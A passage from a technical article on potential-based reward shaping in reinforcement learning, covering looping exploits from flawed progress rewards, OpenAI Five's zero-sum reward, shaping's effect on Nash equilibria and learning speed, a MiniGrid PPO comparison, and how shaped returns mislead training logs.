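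As explained earlier, this change is harmless with the corridor's usual potential. But it can matter if the designer instead uses the potential 2 − (distance)/5, which rises from 0 at the start to 1.8 in the last cell. Potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the goal, so the last step earns 1 for the goal and loses 1.8 in shaping. With the plain difference, walking straight to the goal has a discounted return of 1.00, while walking to the last cell and pacing back and forth until the time limit has a return of about 1.6. An agent that maximizes this return therefore never reaches the goal.

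With potential-based shaping, the same potential gives 0.914 for the straight walk and at most 0.08 for pacing, because the shaping penalizes waiting. The plain difference has no such penalty. Staying at a potential of 1.8 loses 0.018 per step, and the discounted sum of these losses over an endless wait is 1.8, so the agent can't avoid the loss by never finishing.

A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't necessarily solve this. It makes the extra reward per step smaller, but later rewards count for more. The weights on the potentials in the third term add up to 1 − γ^T. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.10 for a 10-step episode and 0.95 for a 300-step one, so in a long episode the agent collects nearly the full average of the potentials it visits.

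### Steps of different lengths

Some designers reward only the direction of each step, giving +1 for moving nearer to the goal and −1 for moving farther away. In the corridor, this equals the plain difference multiplied by ten, because all steps have the same length.

A reward of +1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back may not sum to zero around a loop when steps differ in length. Suppose a robot can shuffle forward 20 centimetres or slide back a metre in one step. Five shuffles and one slide return it to where it started with a total reward of 5 − 1 = 4, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If the reward were the distance gained in metres, the total would be 5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.

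Discounting barely helps. At γ = 0.99, each loop is worth 3.95 and endless looping is worth about 67, so the robot would still do better by looping than by finishing, even with a goal reward of 50. The same problem appears if a program measures the distance correctly but clips large rewards to a fixed range. The clipped penalty for one long retreat no longer cancels the rewards for the short advances. When steps can have any length, a progress reward cancels around every loop only if it is proportional to the change in distance, or in some other potential.

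### OpenAI Five and the other team's average

The best-known reward that sums to zero between opponents comes from the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2018) trained five neural networks, called OpenAI Five, to play it, mostly against copies of themselves. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019.

A match takes about 20,000 moves, so a reward given only for winning would come very late. An earlier agent for one-on-one matches learned from wins and losses alone, but it trained about ten times more slowly and reached only the level of semi-professional players. OpenAI therefore based the reward mostly on things human players track, such as wealth, kills and deaths.

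*Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) lists the weights. The program calculates a score for each hero, and the reward is simply the increase in this score from one moment to the next, so losing health and then recovering it gives a net reward of zero. Gold is an exception because a hero receives a reward of 0.006 for each unit it gains but no penalty for spending it. Otherwise, the hero would be penalized for buying equipment.

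However, both teams can gather gold at the same time, so if they left each other alone, both could collect reward without trying to win. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". If r_A and r_B are the two teams' average rewards, team A's five heroes receive a total of 5r_A − 5r_B and team B's five receive 5r_B − 5r_A, so the ten rewards sum to zero.

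If every hero on the map gains 100 gold, each earns a reward of 0 instead of 0.6. If each hero on one team gains 100 gold and each hero on the other gains 50, heroes on the first team earn 0.3 each and heroes on the second lose 0.3 each.

The subtraction also rewards defence. As dfarhi notes, if attackers earn a reward for destroying a tower, the defenders automatically have a comparable reason to save it. At the end of the match, each winning hero gets a bonus of 2.5, and each losing hero's score falls by 7.5 when its team's main building is destroyed. The subtraction turns these into +10 and −10. A hero can earn the same 10 points by gaining 1,667 more gold than the enemy average at that stage of the match, so gold remains a strong incentive.

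Subtracting the enemy's average reward removes only what both teams gain together. If one team finds a loop that earns it 1 point per lap, its heroes still receive the point and the enemy's heroes lose one. The enemy then has a reason to interrupt the loop, but it may not be able to.

OpenAI Five's rewards also show that the two kinds of cancelling are independent. The program multiplied all rewards by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes, because late stages of a match produce more reward. All ten heroes had the same factor at any moment, so their rewards still summed to zero. But the rewards did not sum to zero around a loop, because a hero that lost its mana (magical energy) and recovered it ten minutes later regained only 60% of the reward it had lost.

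### What shaping does to Nash equilibria

When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore ask whether shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. These policies can be random, as they are for both players in rock-paper-scissors.

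Subtracting the opponent's reward from a player's own can change the equilibria. Suppose two players each choose whether to gather gold or attack. If both gather, each earns 3. If only one attacks, the attacker earns 2 and the other earns 0. If both attack, each earns 1. Mutual gathering and mutual attack are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. After the subtraction, two gatherers earn 0 each, but either could earn 2 by switching to attack, so only mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

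This was the purpose of the change in Dota, but it would be a serious mistake in a game where cooperation is part of the task. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves a related result for agents that share a single reward. For these agents, subtracting an amount that an agent's own action can't affect doesn't change the equilibria in which no player chooses at random. A Dota hero can affect the enemy's average, for example by killing an enemy before it collects any gold, so the subtraction gives the hero a new incentive.

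Potential-based shaping gives no such incentive. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. The proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. Shaping changes that agent's discounted return by −Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does. A change of policy that didn't increase its return before shaping therefore doesn't increase it afterwards, and the same is true for every other agent.

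*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves the result in a different way and allows each player i to have a private potential Φ_i. It also proves the converse: if a player's shaping reward is not potential-based, there is some game in which it changes the equilibrium. The example is a game in which only one player's actions matter, so it is essentially the single-agent counterexample.

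### Private potentials for opponents

Private potentials can make a zero-sum game look as if it were no longer zero-sum. If two opponents' task rewards cancel, the sum of their shaped rewards on each step is

γ[Φ_1(s′) + Φ_2(s′)] − [Φ_1(s) + Φ_2(s)]

which is zero on every step if Φ_2 = −Φ_1, but usually not otherwise. In one-on-one football, for example, a designer might give each player a potential of 0.5 when it is next to the ball and 0 when it isn't. If both players reach the ball on the same step, at γ = 0.99 each receives 0.495, and it looks as if they could profit by cooperating.

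Neither player can keep the shaping reward it gets for approaching the ball, because it has to give the potential back when it leaves the ball or the episode ends. Over an episode, the two players' discounted returns add up to −Φ_1(s_0) − Φ_2(s_0), which neither player can influence. Their interests are therefore still directly opposed, and shaping doesn't change the equilibria. This requires each potential to depend only on the state, each player's shaping to use the discount factor it trains with, and both potentials to be zero wherever an episode ends.

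The learning method may still need the two players' rewards to cancel on every step. Some methods for two-player games store only one player's values and use their negatives as the other player's values. With such a method, the designer should give the second player the potential −Φ_1.

### The same equilibria but a different outcome

A game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents find. Garrido-Merchán describes private potentials as preserving the set of equilibria but not which one is selected. In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium makes little difference to the result because, as Lu and colleagues note, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. For teammates, the choice can matter a great deal.

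Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game based on one by Craig Boutilier. Two agents share all rewards. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks action a or b at the same time. They receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ.

Both agents choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. Taking the safe route is also an equilibrium if the second agent would choose at random on the risky route, because the risky route would then be worth 0 on average. Choosing different actions is never an equilibrium, because either agent could do better by switching.

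The agents used undiscounted Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times. The good potential was 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route and 15 where the agents had matched. The bad potential was the same at the start and on the risky route, but was 15 where the agents had failed to match. Both potentials were zero in all other states.

| Shaping | Share of play that ended in a match | Other result |
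|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Took about 29,000 episodes to settle |
| Good potential | 100% | Overtook the unshaped agents' final rate within 2,000 episodes |
| Bad potential | 0% | Settled on the safe route within 10,000 episodes |

With the bad potential, the agents scored 1 point less per episode than they would have by matching, but it didn't make them settle on different actions from each other. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the same three states, the agents learned to pick different actions. Not counting the bonus at the start, taking the risky route and failing to match then gave a total of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching gave 10 + 10 = 20.

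A single agent with a bad potential should still find the best policy eventually, if it keeps exploring and its learning method converges. Two agents have no such guarantee, because a potential that changes one agent's early choices also changes what its partner experiences and learns. The effect can also be useful. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to an outcome with a higher average reward.

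### A terminal potential that creates an equilibrium

In their proof, Devlin and Kudenko sum rewards over infinitely many steps. Grześ used the same coordination game to show what can go wrong when episodes end. Suppose each episode ends after two steps, the state where the agents have failed to match has a potential of M, and all other potentials are zero. If the program keeps that potential when the episode ends, both agents receive an extra M for failing to match.

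Without discounting, matching is still worth 10 and the safe route 9, but failing to match is now worth M − 10, or 20 if M is 30. Picking different actions is now an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to its partner's action would drop from 20 to 10. Matching is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent can gain 10 by switching away. Both changes occur whenever M exceeds 20, or about 20.2 at γ = 0.99. Setting the potential to zero at the end restores the original equilibria.

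The bad potential in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment was too small to expose this problem. Even if the agents had kept all 15 points, failing to match would have earned them only 5, less than the safe route.

With private potentials, the mistake can also turn partners into opponents. Suppose only the first agent has the potential of 30. It earns 20 when the actions differ and 10 when they match, while the second agent still earns −10 and 10. The first agent wants the actions to differ and the second wants them to match, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The first agent takes the risky route because it expects 15 there, more than the safe route offers. The agents then match only half the time, and their average task reward falls from 10 to 0.

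## How shaping changes learning

The theorem of Ng and colleagues shows that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't address how quickly an agent finds that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for agents that keep their Q-values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at different values.

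### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora's proof compares two agents that use Q-learning. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and the fraction is the learning rate. One agent receives shaping rewards and starts with some table Q_0. The other receives only the task reward and starts with Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same steps, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

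This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true before some later step, and let Q be the shaped agent's table. The unshaped agent's error is then

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum. The error becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the shaped agent's error. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s) after the step.

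In the corridor, a shaped agent whose table starts at zero gets a reward of 0.109 for its first step forward, so its error is 0.109. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of −1 for the first cell and −0.9 for the next, so its error is 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1, which is also 0.109. At a learning rate of 0.5, both agents' estimates for the first cell rise by 0.0545, from 0 to 0.0545 for the shaped agent and from −1 to −0.9455 for the unshaped agent.

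The two agents also behave alike under most rules for choosing actions. These rules, which include picking the highest Q-value with an occasional random move, depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, and adding Φ(s) to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora therefore suggested that designers who use tables should set the initial Q-values to the potential instead of changing the rewards.

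A fixed potential thus only sets the agent's initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites, but those estimates can greatly affect how long it takes to find the goal. Wiewiora warned that if Q-values start below their correct values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. If they start too high and actions always succeed, the time is only polynomial, because trying an action lowers its Q-value and leads the agent to try others.

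### Adding a constant to the potential

The corridor's usual potential is a poor starting guess because it corresponds to Q-values between −1 and −0.1, while even an agent that never reaches the goal has a task return of 0. Suppose the shaped agent's table starts at zero and its first move is to bump into the wall. It receives a reward of 0.01, so its estimate for bumping is now higher than its estimate for stepping forward, which is still zero. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will keep bumping into the wall until the time limit.

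Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the goal removes the trap without changing the best policy. Bumping into the wall then gives a reward of 0, stepping forward from the start gives 0.099, and every step back from a later cell gives a negative reward.

Müller and Kudenko turned this into a general rule. If all estimates start at Q_init, the first update of an ordinary action moves its estimate towards the shaped reward plus γQ_init. The estimate therefore rises only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init. Steps to a higher potential should be above this threshold, and steps to a lower one below it. If every ordinary step has the same task reward r, the designer can make up for both r and Q_init by adding the constant

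b/(γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

to the potential of every state except the endings. This adds b to the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode.

They tested the rule on a grid with a reward only at the goal, using initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the agents with the matching constant learned the task within 250,000 steps. Even the ideal potential, V*, needed suitable initial values. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents using V* learned quickly when their Q-values started at 0, but had not settled after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

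The rule works less well when the constant is large. If each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95, the constant is −20, so the agent gets a shaping reward of about 20 however the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, and some of their agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. These agents either learned very quickly or not at all.

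The rule was also useful for predicting results with deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step. The rule gives b = 1 if the initial estimates are near zero. Agents with b = 1 did best, and only those with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, values of b at or below zero beat no shaping, and positive values failed almost completely.

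A constant can't correct every misleading reward. With a positive potential, any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.9, this threshold is 0.0091. In a corridor of 200 steps where the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, each step forward adds only 0.005, so correct steps near the goal earn a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32 raised to the power of the original potential. With the same γ, any improvement of more than 0.0029 in the original potential then earns a positive shaping reward, however high the potential is.

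### Prediction errors in actor-critic agents

Many current agents don't choose their actions from Q-values. An actor-critic agent has two parts, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates the value V(s) of each state. After each step, the agent calculates the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. PPO, which appeared earlier in the football experiments, combines the errors of several successive steps.

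Khabibullaev and Dandekar show what happens to δ if shaping is added and the critic's estimates shift by −Φ:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the same as without shaping, so the actor learns the same thing. Shaping can therefore help only until the critic has made this shift. A shaped agent whose critic starts at zero learns like an unshaped agent whose critic starts at Φ, which is Wiewiora's result again. The errors match only if the potential is zero at goals and fatal hazards and the agent bootstraps correctly at the time limit.

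Canonaco and colleagues prove a related result for policy-gradient methods, which make actions more or less likely in proportion to the returns that follow them. For these methods, shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of Φ(s) from the return. If two actions lead to returns of 100 and 101, an agent without a baseline strengthens whichever one it tries and needs many samples to learn which is better. With a baseline of 100, it strengthens only the better action. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much less noisy. Agents normally have to estimate a baseline from experience, but a potential can supply one from the first episode.

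### What neural networks and normalisation change

These equivalences are exact when the agent stores its values in a table, but only approximate for most deep reinforcement learning. A designer can't simply set a neural network's initial estimates to Φ, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. These updates may overwrite a state's initial estimate before the agent first reaches that state, whereas the agent receives the shaping reward on every visit.

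The network must also be able to represent V − Φ. This is hard if the potential depends on something the agent can't see, such as its position on a map. The critic then can't fully cancel the shaping rewards, and the remainder affects the actor.

Many programs also normalise rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of their size. Dividing by a fixed number would scale all the prediction errors equally, but the running estimate changes with the shaping and as the agent's behaviour improves. The same goal reward can therefore be larger or smaller after normalisation, depending on the potential and the stage of training.

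### A comparison of potentials with 160 agents

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much these differences matter. They chose their comparisons and statistical tests before the runs, then trained 160 PPO agents, ten for each combination of task, field of view and reward. Within each task, only the reward and the field of view varied.

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. LavaCrossing is the lava grid described earlier, and SimpleCrossing has a wall with one gap instead of the line of lava. The gap moves from episode to episode. The task reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/324 at the goal and zero otherwise. The agent has no memory and sees either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

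One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest walkable route. Each distance was divided by its value at the start. The one-way bonus rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance. Every agent trained for 3 million steps and was tested every 20,000 steps on 20 maps reserved for testing. The table shows the average success rate over all of training and the number of agents out of ten that never learned (those that ended below 10% success).

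| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 56% (1) | 45% (3) | 84% (0) | 0% (10) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 44% (2) | 45% (1) | 79% (0) | Not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 89% (0) | 90% (0) | 88% (0) | 0% (10) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 94% (0) | 82% (0) | 65% (3) | Not tested |

On LavaCrossing, agents trained with the shortest-path potential did clearly better than those trained with the straight-line potential, with both views. They also did better than agents trained on the task reward alone, although with the larger view this difference was only just significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. The shortest-path agents did better than the straight-line agents mostly because they were better at finding the gap. With the larger view, the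 straight-line agents ran out of time before crossing the lava in 23% of their final test episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path agents.

The agents hardly needed shaping on SimpleCrossing. With the small view, the straight-line potential even slowed learning (p = 0.002). None of the 20 agents with the one-way bonus learned, and they moved in loops in almost every test episode, although their bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential.

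The increase in early deaths was largest with the straight-line potential. The table shows the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps.

| View | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

With the small view, the shortest-path agents died more than twice as often as the unshaped ones but still learned much faster. The faster learning is worth the extra deaths in a simulation, but it might not be on a real robot.

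Lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells next to the lava did not help. The agent loses 0.118 when it enters such a cell but gets it back when it leaves, even by stepping into the lava. The penalty also applies to cells the agent has to pass through to use the gap.

### Three agents that never learned

The study's most puzzling result came from SimpleCrossing with the small view, where three of the ten shortest-path agents went round in loops until the time limit and never learned. The other seven ended with success rates of at least 94%, and all ten agents without shaping learned the task.

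A negative potential gives a small reward for standing still, which may have kept some of the shaped agents from learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten more agents with the potential raised by 1, which turns this reward into a penalty. Two of them still never learned, and the group did worse than agents without shaping.

The higher potential creates a new problem that weakens this test. The shortest route is always 12 cells long, so the raised potential is 0.92 in the last cell before the goal, and the agent loses that amount when it enters the goal. The task reward falls with every step, so if the agent takes more than 30 steps, its combined reward for entering the goal is negative. That breaks Müller and Kudenko's condition for the goal, and slow arrivals are to be expected early in training. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents with the raised potential still succeeded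 in under 5% of training episodes, compared with three under the original potential.

The cause is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that a critic with a small view may be unable to learn V − Φ, or that normalisation may scale the shaping rewards incorrectly, but they tested neither. They had also expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less, but their planned measure, the number of steps from the gap to the goal, showed no clear difference between the two views.

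The study covers only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not adjust for each reward. The potentials also use a map that the agent never sees, so the gain may come as much from this extra information as from the form of the reward. The figures on deaths and the experiment with the raised potential were not part of the planned tests. I put the most weight on the difference between the two potentials on LavaCrossing, which appeared with both views, and on the complete failure of the one-way bonus.

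### A humanoid robot that learns to run

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They wanted it to stay upright at a height of 0.6 metres and use its legs symmetrically. Some agents received a reward at every step for how well they met these aims. Others received a reward only for the change in how well they met them, and a third group received neither reward.

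All three groups reached similar performance, and the potentials sped up learning only slightly. They also made training more consistent. The variance between ten runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 without shaping.

The larger advantage of potential-based shaping was in tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its original value. When direct rewards had large weights, the robot ran worse in order to satisfy them, especially the reward for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Performance changed far less with potentials. At the original weights, however, the direct rewards kept the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while with potentials it averaged 0.639 metres.

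However, Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping reward because training was unstable with it. Their robot acts 100 times a second, so its potential changes very little between steps, and with discounting many small improvements would have earned a negative reward. As explained earlier, leaving out the discount adds 1% of the potential to the reward at every step, which is equivalent to a direct reward at a hundredth of the weight. That would explain why a tenfold increase did so little harm, and also means the experiment didn't test exact policy invariance.

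### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

If V* is the ideal potential, an agent could use its current estimate of V* instead of waiting for a designer to supply one. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

where Q is the agent's latest estimate and η is a constant. The potential changes with every update, and they prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't apply.

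When the agent stores its values in a table, learning provably converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The values then settle at the correct values divided by 1 + η, so the best action doesn't change. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005.

Their tests on 40 Atari games used η from 0.5 to 10, all far above this limit. They trained DQN agents for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting, and chose the best of six η values for each game. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but in six games even the best setting was worse than no shaping. Choosing η after seeing the scores makes the gains look larger than they would be for someone who had to pick it in advance. Across all the games, an η of about 2 worked best.

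It's not obvious why this should work at all, since the potential contains nothing the agent doesn't already know. Adamczyk and colleagues offer a partial answer for the simplest method of learning state values. There, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the learning rate. Taking out a factor of 1 + η gives

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

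When the shaping potential is η times the agent's own value estimate, shaping is equivalent to ordinary learning with a higher learning rate and smaller rewards. At η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third. For Q-values, the update also includes a term that depends on the gap between the chosen action's value and the best action's value. Some of the gain from this shaping on Atari could therefore come from faster updates.

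### When shaping reduces the data an agent needs

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to tell from the rewards which action is best. At the start of the corridor, the horizon is 10 with the task reward alone, because the agent receives no reward before the goal. With the usual potential, it is 1, because a step forward immediately earns more than bumping into the wall.

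One simple algorithm tries every possible plan as long as the horizon, keeps the best first action and then moves on to the next state. With two actions that always succeed, a horizon of 10 requires trying 2^10, or 1,024, plans per state, while a horizon of 1 requires only two. The total number of states doesn't matter, because the algorithm only has to learn about those that a good policy visits.

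The exponential growth comes partly from trying whole plans. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) points out that on an open grid only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells lie within H steps of a starting cell, or 221 for a horizon of 10. An algorithm that learned about cells instead of plans could therefore need much less data, although a shorter horizon would still help.

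Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. They gave the learner the same shaping signal at different intervals, each time averaged over the actions since the previous signal. The table shows how many episodes of about 30 actions the learner needed before the walker first covered 11 metres.

| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
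| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The reward horizon also helps to explain why the straight-line potential did so little on LavaCrossing. In the earlier example of an agent behind a wall, the route around the wall takes 11 steps. With a straight-line potential, the agent has to follow that route for nine steps before it has earned more than it would have by staying put, compared with one step with a shortest-path potential.

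*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the environment an agent can ignore. The designer supplies a rough guess Ṽ(s) of the best value of each state, and a factor β large enough that the true value never exceeds βṼ(s). The algorithm uses the guess to limit its value estimates and scale its exploration bonuses.

Suppose an agent is at a junction where going left is worth 0.9 and the area on the right is guessed to be worth 0.4. If β is 1.5, the right can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops going there and never has to explore what lies beyond. If β is 3, the limit is 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so the agent can't rule out going right.

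Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses during training compared with the best policy. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the number of states that the agent can't rule out using the guess, so halving that number cuts the term by about 29%. The proof doesn't cover potential-based shaping, because the algorithm they analyze never adds a difference of potentials to the reward.

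In their simulations, the guess helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the half leading away from the goal. It helped much less when the agent started at the far end, where ordinary exploration already led towards the goal.

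## What a return means once shaping is included

Policy invariance applies to the discounted return, but training logs usually show the undiscounted sum of all rewards the agent received, including shaping. A designer can therefore implement potential-based shaping correctly and still find that the agents with higher logged returns are the worse ones. In the corridor, an agent that never leaves the start has a higher logged return than one that walks straight to the goal.

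### The undiscounted shaping sum

The shaping reward for a step, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) minus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). When a log adds these up without discounting, the plain differences cancel except at the two ends of the episode, but the other part accumulates:

Σ F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ) [Φ(s_1) + Φ(s_2) + … + Φ(s_T)]

Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive this sum and point out that with a negative potential, the last term grows with the length of the episode. The 0.01 that a corridor agent gains each time it bumps into the wall only makes up for the delay to later shaping rewards. The log doesn't account for that delay, so the 0.01 looks like a net gain.

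On the straight walk through the corridor, the potentials after the start add up to −4.5. The shaping sum is 1 + 0.045, and with the goal reward the logged return is 2.045. An agent that bumps into the wall until the time limit collects 0.01 on each of 300 steps, for a logged return of 3.0. The discounted returns put the two in the right order, with 1.914 for the walk and 0.951 for the bumping. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit would make the logged return even more misleading, because the last bump would give 1 instead of 0.01 and raise the total to 3.99.

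The table adds two other ways of behaving. The figures for the coin-flip agent are averages.

| Behaviour | Success rate | Discounted task return | Discounted shaped return | Undiscounted shaped return (the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 100% | 0.914 | 1.914 | 2.045 |
| Picks moves by coin flip | 96% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.66 |
| Waits at the start for 100 steps, then walks | 100% | 0.334 | 1.334 | 3.045 |
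| Never leaves the start | 0% | 0 | 0.951 | 3.000 |

The best agent has the lowest logged return. If an agent began by moving at random and learned to walk straight to the goal, its logged return would fall from 2.66 to 2.045, and a designer with no other information might conclude that training had failed.

The logged return can also rise while the agent never reaches the goal. Suppose the corridor again has a pit beside the cell five steps from the goal. An agent that walks to that cell and jumps into the pit logs a return of 1.035. If it then learns to avoid the pit by waiting at the start, its logged return nearly triples to 3.0, but its success rate is still zero. If it later learns to reach the goal, the logged return drops by about a third.

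The severity of this problem depends on both the time limit and the discount factor. Waiting at the start overtakes the straight walk only after 205 steps, so with a limit of 200 the logged returns would still rank the two correctly. With γ = 0.999 and the usual limit of 300, the logged return is only 0.3 for waiting, compared with about 2.0 for the straight walk. The number to check is (1 − γ)T, where T is the time limit, because an agent can collect that many times the size of its potential just by staying where it is. In the original corridor setup, this number is 3.

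With a positive potential, the last term is negative and long episodes lose return instead. If the designer adds 1 to the corridor's potential everywhere except at the goal, the logged return is 0.955 for the straight walk and 0 for waiting at the start. This is the right order, but an agent that walks to the last cell before the goal and paces back and forth there gets −1.72, far worse than an agent that never moves.

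### Failed runs that logged more than successful episodes

The November 2026 grid-world study produced this reversal with real agents. In the three shortest-path runs that never learned to cross the small grid with a wall, episodes that ran out of time collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. If an agent stayed at a constant distance from the goal for all 324 steps, the formula implies that it was about 8 to 9.5 cells away, compared with 12 at the start. These agents had made little progress, which increased their logged totals.

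In that study, waiting raised the logged return over most of the grid, even though the task reward falls by about 0.0028 with every step. Waiting for a step at a distance of b cells from the goal adds 0.01 × b/12 in shaping, which is more than 0.0028 whenever the agent is at least four cells away.

The straight-line potential gave similar totals. Episodes that timed out collected 2.05 to 2.50 in shaping alone, compared with 11.0 to 11.5 for the one-way bonus. A designer who knows that a finished task is worth about 2 would notice a total of 11 but could mistake 2.3 for good performance. On the lava grid, a quick death gives a little over 1 in shaping, so an agent that went from dying quickly to timing out could double its logged return without ever reaching the goal.

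When Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the shortest-path potential by 1, the order of the two outcomes changed. In the eight of those runs that learned, shaping contributed between −0.61 and −0.85 to episodes that timed out and between −0.10 and −0.16 to those that reached the goal. Which outcome looked better therefore depended on the constant in the potential, which is unrelated to the task.

The high totals alone don't explain why three runs with the original potential failed. The agents trained on discounted returns, which are lower for episodes that run out of time than for episodes that reach the goal.

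### Different starting distances

Discounting the logged rewards would remove the term that grows with episode length but would leave −Φ(s_0), which depends on where the episode starts. In the corridor, an agent that starts d steps from the goal and walks straight there has a discounted shaped return of 0.99^(d−1) + d/10. Moving the start from 10 steps away to 2 makes the episode easier and raises the task return from 0.914 to 0.99, but it lowers the shaped return from 1.914 to 1.19.

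This matters most when the designer changes the starting states during training. A common approach for hard tasks is to start the agent near the goal and gradually move the starting point farther away. If a corridor agent walked perfectly at every stage, its shaped return would still rise from 1.19 to 1.914 because its episodes were getting harder.

Random starts cause a milder problem by adding noise to the shaped return. If every distance from 1 to 10 is equally likely, the straight walker's shaped return varies about nine times as much between episodes as its task return does, so a designer would need nearly 90 times as many episodes to measure the average equally precisely. Testing two agents from the same list of starting states removes this noise from the comparison, because both get the same −Φ(s_0) each time.

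If the potential changes during training, the offset changes too. Suppose a program learns its potential from images, and an update raises the potential of the starting state from 0.3 to 0.5. The discounted shaped return immediately falls by 0.2, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. A return curve over many such updates mixes changes in the agent with changes in the potential.

### Percentages and fixed thresholds

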